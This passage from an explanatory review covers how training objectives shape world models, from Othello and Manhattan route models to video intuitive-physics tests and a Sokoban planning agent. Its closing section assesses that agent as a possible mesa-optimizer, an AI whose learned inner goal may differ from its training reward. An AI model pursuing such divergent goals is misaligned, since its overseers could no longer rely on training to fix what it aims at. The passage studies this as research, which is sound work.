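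The relevant feature is the most frequent token so far, which is A after the first four tokens. The fifth token is random, so the best possible loss in predicting it is log 3, or about 1.10, whether or not the model encodes the feature. The direct part of the gradient therefore does not train the model to encode it here. After the tenth token, the same feature lets the model predict the next token perfectly.

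The other two parts can still produce the feature after the fourth token. An attention head uses the same weights at every position, so one that counts tokens at position ten also counts the tokens up to position four. Later positions can also read what the model stored at position four, so training to reduce the loss at those positions can lead the model to store it.

Rofin and colleagues tested this by using myopic training to block pre-caching and separate weights for the two halves of the sequence to block sharing. During the random half, probes detected the feature least reliably when both were blocked, and more reliably when either was allowed. When neither was blocked, the feature came mostly from sharing until the tenth token, where the model needs it to predict the next token.

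Majority requires only one layer of attention, so even myopic models solved it. In a harder version, the model must identify the token that most often followed A. The first layer has to mark each token that comes after an A, and the second layer counts the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens that come next, and myopic models reached only 76% accuracy on the first answer, compared with 99% to 100% for the others. Induction circuits also begin by recording the previous token for a later layer to use, so pre-caching probably helps explain how they form.

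### Useful and useless squares

Rofin and colleagues call an occupied Othello square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a six-layer model on about 5 million random games and measured the influence of each part of the gradient on 16 central squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
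|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Useless squares received no reliable direct signal, but the pre-cached and shared parts both helped the model encode them. The shared part appears to be larger, plausibly because a square that is useless on one turn may decide which moves are legal a few turns later, and the same weights compute its colour each time. Probes also read useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer, with the largest gaps in the deepest layers.

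All these figures come from one training run, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs. The influences also varied considerably over the course of a game. The myopic model, in which pre-caching was blocked, provides separate evidence that pre-caching matters for representing the board. It trained less stably, predicted legal moves less well and encoded the board much less accurately.

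The same argument should apply beyond next-token prediction. A masked model also uses the same weights at every position, and its positions attend to one another, so training can reinforce features at positions where they have no immediate use. The shared and pre-cached parts therefore explain how next-token prediction can produce a world model, but not why it would do so better than other objectives.

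### Pre-caching in language

Rofin and colleagues next trained tiny language models on children's stories, using ten random seeds. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which means the models assigned the correct token less than half as much probability on average. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before, so simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching.

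The clearest exception among the tested features was a token's position in the full story. The models received only 64-token excerpts, so they had to infer this position from the content. In the middle two of the four layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than the direct signal did.

The size of the increase in loss is somewhat surprising because the models trained on children's stories were so small. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in language models the size of GPT-2, which are much larger than the story models, and more in Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. The experiments are hard to compare, though, because the story models also trained for only 1,000 steps on unusually simple text.

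Repeating the training of a large model to track its gradients would be very expensive. For Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions:

Q = total change in predictions further ahead / change in the next-token prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 nats and later predictions by 0.06 nats in total, Q is 3. A high Q suggests the feature is mainly pre-cached. One feature for class and method definitions in code had a Q of about 13,700, while a feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011. Features related to code and text structure were more common at both extremes than in the middle.

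They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single activation vector. Features with a high Q contributed less to this map than those with a low Q. Much of the information about upcoming tokens therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the next one, in line with the breadcrumbs hypothesis. However, Q describes the finished model, not how training produced it. A linear map could also miss pre-cached features that affect later tokens only in combination with other information. For example, a feature that records an open bracket may matter a great deal later without indicating which token comes next. The test also does not settle whether language models plan.

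### Good predictions from a poor map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) showed that accurate next-token prediction is weak evidence of a world model. Consider a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 encodes nothing about the board, yet its next move would be legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

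They therefore tested longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are legal after only one of them. They tested the two Othello-GPT models and Transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered distances, or random walks. In the table, the legal-move rates for Othello come from Li and colleagues.

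| Training data | Top prediction legal | Same state, same continuations | Different states, differences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | About 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 95% | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98% | 100% |

The two Othello models have the same architecture and objective, but only the one trained on random games passed, so the objective alone doesn't guarantee a coherent world model. The random-game model also had far more data, so its success could come from either the amount or the variety of its training games. In the Manhattan experiments, variety seems to matter more. The model trained on altered shortest paths was much larger than the one trained on ordinary shortest paths and had more than ten times as many training routes,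 but it did no better overall.

Poor results on these tests had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The gradient account suggests that this happened because shortest routes seldom include a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so encoding the information needed to recover would do little to reduce the loss at any position.

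### When models merge different boards

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later examined how models generalise to new tasks (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled lists of moves, and checked which labels it gave to other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that uses the board to generalise should give the same label to two lists that produce the same board, and often different labels when the boards differ.

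On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the pretrained Transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained model. This second score was lower for different boards with the same legal next moves (0.46) than for boards with different legal moves (0.63). Four other architectures, including Mamba, showed the same pattern. The models tended to treat different boards as the same when both required the same immediate prediction.

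The pretrained models still carried useful information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Transformer to report which colour had more discs, pretraining raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. Pretraining also helped on two other tasks that depended on the board.

The researchers found a more severe failure in a Transformer trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different and meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. Part of the force law would be hard to learn from these orbits because the mass of a small planet has almost no effect on its path, but this cannot fully explain the failure. The model did not recover the law even when given two force values from each test system, which provide a clue to the masses, or in a further experiment that used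 pairs of bodies with similar masses.

### Why the board is both readable and fragile

Rofin and colleagues' results can account for the successful probes and the merged boards. The direct part of the gradient favours squares that affect the next move, so the model encodes those most strongly. Boards that differ only in other squares will have more similar representations, and a fine-tuned model can easily treat them alike. Probes can still read the other squares because the pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient provide some signal for them.

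This also explains how the random-game model could pass the 2024 test while similar models did poorly on the 2025 one. The earlier test required only legal continuations, which pretraining rewards directly, and the model can recompute the board from the moves at each step. The later test depended on which differences between boards the model relies on when it learns something new.

The connection is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a single model. Rofin and colleagues changed one disc at a time and used linear probes, while Vafa and colleagues compared whole boards and measured generalisation after fine-tuning. *MetaOthello* (2026) offers a way to test it, because it defines a family of games by their starting board, the rule for legal moves and the rule for updating the board. Researchers could change only the rule for legal moves, so that different squares become useful. If the gradient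 account is right, probes should then read the newly useful squares more easily, and the model should be less likely to merge boards that differ on those squares.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether models use the board state that probes find. It reports that the gradient of a board probe was almost orthogonal to the gradient of the next-token prediction, even when training included an extra loss for the board. A small change along the probe's gradient would therefore alter the probe's output but barely affect the predicted move. The editing experiments show that larger changes across several layers do affect Othello-GPT's moves, so the board representation plays some causal role in that model.

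### Seven models with one objective

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested whether the Othello results hold for other language models by training GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on the same kinds of games. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to about 3% to 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

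Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps between the models' final representations and measured the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%, which they interpret as evidence that the models learn similar features of the board.

The similarity scores are weaker evidence for a shared world model than the low error rates suggest, because they come from models trained on only 20,000 games. With that much training, the models trained on random games predicted illegal moves about 24% to 38% of the time. The alignment method may also inflate some scores. For BART and Mistral, the similarity on random games was 79.1% when the method was given the matching positions and 97.2% when it had to find them. Scores for untrained models would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

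All seven models learned Othello by predicting the next move, including BART and T5, which normally learn by restoring corrupted text. For these two, the encoder received the first move of a game, and the decoder learned to generate the rest one move at a time. The similarity scores come from versions without any earlier language training, so restoring corrupted text played no part in them. The models' agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but it provides little evidence about whether another objective would produce the same world model.

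## Do other objectives produce better world models?

A model that predicts only the next token can work out an Othello board again from the full list of moves at every step, so it has little reason to keep the whole board in one place. Several newer objectives supply a reason by making a single activation vector responsible for more of the future. They aim for a belief state, a summary b of the tokens so far that predicts the rest of the sequence as well as the tokens themselves would:

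p(later tokens | b) = p(later tokens | all tokens so far)

For a model that gives directions through Manhattan, the current junction and the destination are nearly a belief state, because the route that led to the junction adds almost no information about the directions still to come.

### Several tokens, or both ends of a text

Multi-token prediction is the simplest addition. From the vector hₜ at position t, the model predicts the next K tokens instead of one:

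L = − Σ (k = 1 to K) log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | hₜ)

Training a model to predict several future tokens gives a direct training signal at position t to information that matters only a few tokens later. In ordinary training, that information gets only the indirect signals that the gradient account describes. But the model predicts each token separately, so it can still fail to distinguish different situations. Suppose one history leads to AA or BB, and another to AB or BA, with equal probability in each case. For both histories, each of the next two tokens is A half the time, so the model can give them the same vector without making its predictions from that position worse. A joint version predicts the second token from hₜ and the true first token. This separates the two histories, but it doesn't separate histories whose continuations differ only beyond the tokens it predicts.

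The belief state transformer uses one network to read the beginning of a text and another to read the end, and predicts the words at each edge of the gap. Given "the early" and "the worm", it has to predict "bird", which follows the first part, and "catches", which comes before the second. Each network summarizes its part in a single vector, and training cuts the same text in many places, so the vector for "the early" has to help with gaps of every length. The number of possible cuts grows with the square of the text's length, which makes training slow. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, measured 0.89 training steps per second for this design, even with only a tenth of the cuts, and 3.09 for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters.

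### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues' own method, NextLat, trains a model to make its next vector predictable. A small network g receives the final-layer vector hₜ and the true next token, and estimates the vector that the model will compute one position later:

ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The loss has three terms:

L = L_next-token + λ₁ · dist(stop(hₜ₊₁), ĥₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL(p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊₁))

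The first is the usual next-token loss. The second is the distance between the estimated and the real vector, where stop again means that training does not adjust the target. The third compares the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. The network g can also predict several steps ahead by taking its own output as input. After training, developers can discard g and use the model as usual.

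The second term discourages the model from relying on attention to look up earlier information. Suppose hₜ₊₁ contains a fact that the model fetched through attention from the first token of the text. The network g has no access to that token, so it can estimate hₜ₊₁ well only if hₜ already contained the fact. The same argument then applies to hₜ₋₁.

Teoh and colleagues turn this into a proof that works backwards from the end of the sequence. They assume that hₜ always gives the correct next-token probabilities and that g always predicts the next vector exactly. The second-to-last vector is then a belief state, because only one token remains and the vector predicts it correctly. If hₜ₊₁ is a belief state, hₜ must be one too, because hₜ gives the probabilities for the next token, and g can compute hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and that token. The proof only requires predicting one step ahead, and longer predictions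 only add to the training signal.

The theorem guarantees that the vector keeps enough information, but not that it drops the rest. A vector that stored every past token would also satisfy both assumptions, yet it would differ between two routes to the same junction. Any merging of equivalent histories has to come from something else, such as the limited width of the vector or the simplicity of g, and experiments are needed to determine whether it happens.

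### Manhattan again

Teoh and colleagues trained four models on the random walks through Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues had used. Every model's top prediction was always a legal next turn, so only harder tests could reveal differences between them.

| Added to next-token prediction | Valid routes | Same junction, same continuation | Effective dimensions | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
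| Nothing | 97.0% | 65% | 160 | 85% |
| Further tokens, separately | 98.1% | 64% | 58 | 95% |
| Further tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 32% | 216 | 87% |
| Next hidden state (NextLat) | 98.7% | 71% | 53 | 95% |

The detour test replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time. Effective dimensions measure how many directions the vectors spread over, and representing a city with 4,580 junctions should not require many.

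NextLat did best overall, but multi-token prediction matched it on detours and came close on dimensions, so any form of looking further ahead seems to produce those gains. NextLat adds the six-point rise in treating equivalent routes alike, but the training setup may have a larger effect. The plain model scored 65% in Teoh and colleagues' experiments, compared with 50% in Vafa's, after six passes through the data instead of one and with a much deeper network. Teoh and colleagues also tested shorter routes, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

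The methods differ more clearly on the Countdown arithmetic task. With a horizon of one step beyond the next token, NextLat solved 54.8% of the problems and multi-token prediction 39.2%. The belief state transformer, which has no such limit, solved 42.3%, and plain next-token prediction 33.1%. Predicting the hidden state without the probability term still gave 50.7%, so the hidden state accounts for most of the gain. With a horizon of eight steps, multi-token prediction reached 57.3% and NextLat 58.7%. Predicting vectors therefore seems to be mainly a way to get the benefit of a long horizon with less computation.

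In another task, several arms lead out from a central node, and the model has to give the path to the end of one of them. The hard part is choosing the first step, because after that the model can follow the listed connections. NextLat solved nearly every case on all three graph shapes. The belief state transformer solved the two smaller shapes but began to fail on the largest.

In a further experiment, Teoh and colleagues used NextLat to train a two-layer Transformer to track how a series of rearrangements reorders five items. They trained it on sequences of 12 rearrangements and tested it on sequences of 36. The Transformer failed on the longer sequences, but the small network g, running on its own after the first token, was more than 95% accurate. Only g had learned a reusable rule for updating the state, so the better world model may end up in the part that developers would normally throw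 away.

The benefits are much smaller in ordinary language. After training on 100 billion tokens of web text, a NextLat model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2% on a set of language tests, compared with 58.8% for a plain model of the same size. NextLat was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Its small network did learn to follow the text. When trained to look two steps beyond the next token, it could draft encyclopedia text well enough for the main model to accept more than four further tokens at a time. But Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the representations, so nobody yet knows whether NextLat gives a language model different features or only arranges the same ones more compactly.

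### Shortcuts between histories with the same future

Looking further ahead can also damage a world model, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, showed with two short paths:

A → C → E

B → D → E

Suppose that a model predicts the first step from A with weight c on C and weight d on D, and that C and D lead to E with weights u and v. Its score for reaching E two steps after A is then

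score = c·u + d·v

Two-step training has to raise this score. It can do so by raising c, which is correct, or by raising d, which strengthens a connection from A to D that never occurs in the data. In a small linear model, two-step training strengthened both connections, while next-token training strengthened only the real one.

The effect also appeared in six-layer Transformers that learned routes through graphs with 100 nodes. Zhong and colleagues looked at cases where an illegal move would lead towards the same future as a legal one. On a random graph, next-token prediction gave legal moves a total probability of 0.995, and four-token prediction gave them 0.985. The difference is small, but one illegal move makes the whole route invalid. If every step of a ten-step route were like these cases, a model that sampled its moves would produce a legal route 95% of the time with next-token prediction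 and 86% of the time with four-token prediction.

Their repair, LSE-MTP, adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the vector the model uses to predict a later token towards the hidden state it computes after reading the steps in between. The other pulls the vector towards the later token's embedding. In the same test, LSE-MTP raised the legal probability from 0.985 to 0.990, still lower than with next-token prediction.

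The first term resembles NextLat, but NextLat's small network receives the true intermediate tokens, so it has one definite target. LSE-MTP predicts the later state without those tokens. When several routes are possible, squared error pulls its prediction towards their average, the problem Dinh and Vo identified for latent prediction in text.

Zhong and colleagues also tested their models on Manhattan, using shortest paths instead of random walks. The table's third column measures whether the continuations that a model allows after one history but not another match the real map.

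| Objective | Same junction and goal, same continuations | Differences correctly recognised | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 10.8% | 35.7% | 69.2% |
| Four tokens | 11.9% | 29.8% | 70.8% |
| Eight tokens | 11.4% | 29.3% | 71.6% |
| Four tokens, repaired | 13.5% | 32.7% | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens, repaired | 14.3% | 28.5% | 73.3% |

Multi-token prediction makes the model slightly better at merging equivalent histories and worse at separating different ones. The repair recovers about half of the lost ability to separate histories when the model predicts four tokens, but none by this measure when it predicts eight.

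The hidden states of the smaller models also suggest that some of the merging is indiscriminate. On the random graph, four-token prediction raised the similarity between histories with the same goal and position from 0.29 to 0.44, but it raised the similarity between histories with the same goal and different positions even more, from 0.11 to 0.30. Zhong and colleagues call the increases in their control comparisons minor, but this one is not minor. On a graph that imitates a street network, the increase was concentrated in histories that share a position, as it should be.

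None of these additions has increased how often models merge equivalent Manhattan routes by more than about six percentage points, a much smaller gain than Vafa and colleagues got by training on random walks instead of shortest paths. For sequence models, more varied training data has so far improved world models more than changing the objective has.

### Measuring surprise in video

The strongest claim for another objective comes from research on video. Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and recording which they look at longer. In an impossible event, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen drops. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to neural networks in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

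Their main model, V-JEPA, learns by latent prediction. It hides large blocks of a video and predicts its own representation of the hidden parts. To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues give it the first C frames of a short window, let it predict the representation of the next M frames, and compare the prediction with the representation of what really happens:

surprise = ‖pred(first C frames) − representation(next M frames)‖₁

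The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences. The window then slides along the video, and averaging the surprise across positions gives one score. The model is correct on a pair if the impossible video scores higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The pairing is essential because the differences are small. For videos about whether objects continue to exist, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones.

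The largest version of V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. Because the language models produce only text, Garrido and colleagues tested them differently, showing them both videos in a pair and asking which was impossible.

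V-JEPA did much better on some physical principles than on others. Five smaller versions averaged 86% on IntPhys tests of whether objects persist, compared with 51% for untrained networks. They scored 98% on GRASP tests of whether unsupported objects fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks. They did not significantly outperform untrained networks on whether objects keep their colour, pass through each other or move when struck.

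Garrido and colleagues then varied how they trained V-JEPA:

- **Data.** Training only on short clips of hand movements left the model near chance on IntPhys, and tutorial videos gave the best results. With just 128 hours of tutorials, repeated many times, the model still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys.
- **Size.** Larger networks did better, but one with 115 million parameters scored above 85%.
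- **Hidden parts.** Hiding random patches instead of large blocks cost about 5 points on IntPhys, although it costs about 20 on recognising actions. Also hiding the last quarter of each video, which makes training more like the test, gave slightly worse results than the standard method.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in an abstract representation space is the key factor. Their variations show that changing what is hidden from the model has little effect, but none of them changes only the prediction target from representations to pixels. For that comparison, they rely on VideoMAEv2, which was also trained on different data.

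### A harder test

The differences largely disappeared on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a successor to IntPhys. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. The paper's results for both benchmarks include Cosmos, a second model that predicts future video.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
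| V-JEPA | Its own representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Its own representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed video, for generation | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 have the same score, and each model's score is its best from several settings. Including Cosmos also makes the older benchmark's support for latent prediction less clear. Cosmos predicts the compressed code of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct video, so Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel predictor. It still came within two points of V-JEPA 2. An objective that has to preserve the picture can therefore produce a high surprise score, at least in simple scenes.

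Bordes and colleagues name memory as a likely cause of the poor results on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, and a model that retains no information about a hidden object cannot register an error when the object fails to return. The results therefore do not prove that the models have learned no physics.

Training on video closer to what children see did not help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A masked autoencoder trained on the same video scored 53%, and V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52% in the same test. All these scores are close to chance, so they cannot show which data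 or objective is better. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need information about movement and action.

### Does the surprise measure favour latent prediction?

A pixel predictor can fail the surprise test even if it knows that objects persist. Suppose that a ball rolls behind a screen and will reappear in one of ten equally likely places. A network that minimises squared error in pixels does best by predicting a faint ball, at a tenth of full brightness, in all ten. If the ball reappears, the error is

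0.9² + 9 · 0.1² = 0.90

If the ball has vanished, the error is only

10 · 0.1² = 0.10

The model fails the test because its error is lower for the impossible event. A latent predictor may represent that a ball is present without representing its exact position. It would then predict "one ball", with no error if the ball returns and a large error if it doesn't.

The pixel predictor doesn't have this problem with the reverse event, in which a ball appears from nowhere. It predicts an empty scene and makes an error only if the ball appears. IntPhys balances the two kinds of event, so a predictor with this weakness would get about half of the pairs right, which is about what it would get by guessing. Whether this explains VideoMAEv2's low score is unknown, but researchers should rule it out before concluding that models don't learn physics from pixel prediction.

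Other choices in the test affect the result less. Garrido and colleagues picked the number of visible frames that gave the best score for each principle, but they did this for every model, and V-JEPA stayed above chance when the number was fixed. A more basic problem is that surprise averaged over the whole scene cannot show what caused it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that a model may be reacting to some other difference between the videos. *LikePhys* (2025) says the method is hard to apply to video diffusion models that generate from text, and compares likelihoods instead.

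Trained probes avoid the problem of blurred predictions because they read a network's activations rather than its forecast. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used them to test three video diffusion models and other networks, such as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, on IntPhys 2. All scored between about 55% and 68%, and the diffusion models did about as well as the others overall. The diffusion models scored slightly higher on whether objects pass through each other, but lower on whether objects keep their form. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input scored at chance, so the models must compute the relevant information themselves.

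This is the best evidence that the advantage of latent prediction comes partly from the test. It is not decisive, because the scores are low and a probe, which learns from labelled examples, might pick up cues that have little to do with physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish an understanding of physics from a general ability to follow change over time. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) still repeats the original contrast, citing earlier work that found an understanding of physics emerges in latent video predictors while pixel-based ones stay near chance. It also introduces pairs of videos that a model can judge only by combining sight and sound.

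Measuring surprise is useful for a robot that plans by comparing forecasts, because it needs predictions in which a missing object stands out. Latent prediction has an advantage there. Probes are more relevant to whether a network contains a world model at all, and their results don't clearly favor any objective.

### Do learned world models converge?

If a shared world pushes networks towards one representation, models that predict how that world changes should be a good place to look for it. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), using small networks that predict the result of an action in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object. Each network received images through a frozen vision encoder and learned to predict that encoder's representation of the next frame. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP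 (trained to match images with captions), MAE (a masked autoencoder) and ResNet (a convolutional network).

The researchers measured neighbour overlap between the predictors' internal activations, using a predictor built on a small DINOv2 as the reference. Over ten passes through the data, predictors built on SigLIP and MAE grew more similar to the reference in most tasks, while the one built on ResNet remained dissimilar. After the first pass, the similarity between predictors was usually lower than the similarity between their encoders, and it then often rose again, so it was not simply carried over from the encoders. The broad pattern held when training was extended to up to 50 passes, but the predictors did not steadily converge further.

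They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapter networks. The predictors share some usable structure, but they are not interchangeable. In an easy maze, the combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP reached the goal 90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the two original models. With MAE's layers first, success on that task fell to 2% or less, although the intact MAE model succeeded more than half the time.

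The difference in architecture is only one possible cause of ResNet's isolation. ResNet's features do not fit the patch-based format of the other encoders, but its predictor was also by far the worst at planning in most tasks.

The encoders learned from different objectives, but the predictors all learned to predict the next representation. Their partial convergence shows that a shared objective can reduce differences inherited from the encoders. To test whether different objectives lead to the same world model, researchers could use one encoder and one environment, train some predictors to predict representations and others to predict pixels, and compare their internal activations.

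## Does goal-like structure come from reward, or can prediction produce it?

A next-token predictor can encode an Othello board because the legal moves depend on the board's state. Most text also depends on what its writer is trying to achieve, so a predictor may have to encode goals as well. A goal is more directly useful to an agent trained with reward, because the agent's actions affect what happens next and how much reward it receives.

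Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system contains anything like a goal. A river reaches the sea although nothing in it represents the sea. A successful probe is not enough either, because it could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Hanna and Ameisen say a language model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. For an agent to count as planning, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

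Combining these requirements, and adding one about replacing the target, gives a test with four criteria. A car's satellite navigation system meets all of them:

- **Encoding.** The system's internal state holds a target or future outcome, such as the address the driver typed in.
- **Steering.** Changing this encoding changes what the system does on the way, such as which turns it recommends.
- **Evaluation.** The system compares alternatives by their expected results, such as two routes by their travel times.
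- **Retargeting.** If a new target replaces the old one, the same machinery works towards it.

A system can meet some of these criteria and not others, so goal-like structure is a matter of degree.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

The best evidence from reward-trained agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small grid onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied DRC, a recurrent network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, so nothing in its design simulates the game. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

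Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes that read only the network's vector at that square did far better than probes that received the level itself. The predicted directions form routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes change. In one level, the network replaced its initial direct route, which was blocked, with a longer one.

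To test whether these plans steer the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a long path to the boxes and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the direction for entering the long path to its first square. The agent then took the long path to solve 90% to 99% of the levels, depending on the layer. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of levels, with large differences between draws. In levels where a box had a short and a long route, the intervention worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

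The plans also improve with thinking time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately as the network kept computing. They repeated the measurements on checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training and found that extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point where the probes could decode its plans reliably.

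In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 store future moves and are called path channels. If a box will move right from a square, a channel for "right" is active at that square, so researchers can read the plan without a probe. Erasing the contents of the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

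Suppose that a box stands at the left end of a corridor and its target is three squares to the right. In simplified form, the network plans as follows:

1. It activates the "right" channel at the box's square and at the square just before the target.
2. Small sets of weights called plan extension kernels copy this activation to neighbouring squares, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two segments meet.
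3. If there is a wall in the way, the network puts a negative activation there. The same kernels carry it back along the path, which erases the path and lets another emerge.
4. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Interventions support this account. After Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. Four other training runs produced the same kinds of components.

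### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a model organism of mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer in 2019 for an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Training optimizes a network by searching for weights that earn more reward. A mesa-optimizer produced by that search runs a search of its own, and the goal of this inner search may differ from the reward.

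The Sokoban network clearly meets the encoding and steering criteria, but the case for evaluation is weaker. Targets contribute positive activation to a path and obstacles contribute negative activation, so the path channels somewhat resemble value estimates. But the agent lost 0.1 reward for every step in training, so a full value estimate would depend on path length, which the channels do not represent. The network favours short routes mainly because they connect sooner. If each end of a route grew by one square per round, a route of four squares would be complete after two rounds and a route of eight after four. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

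The network can work towards targets wherever they are in a level, and Bush and colleagues saw it plan in levels with extra boxes and targets. But the aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the weights that start paths there. The interventions described above change the agent's route but not its destination. Eight of the network's channels mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, so researchers could write a false target into these channels to test more directly whether the network can be retargeted.

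The label "mesa-optimizer" therefore fits if it means any network that has learned to search for ways to reach something, but it fits less well if it requires an explicit objective by which the network scores outcomes. The mismatch with the reward is also mild, since the agent still prefers short routes even though its path channels don't account for the penalty on each step.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

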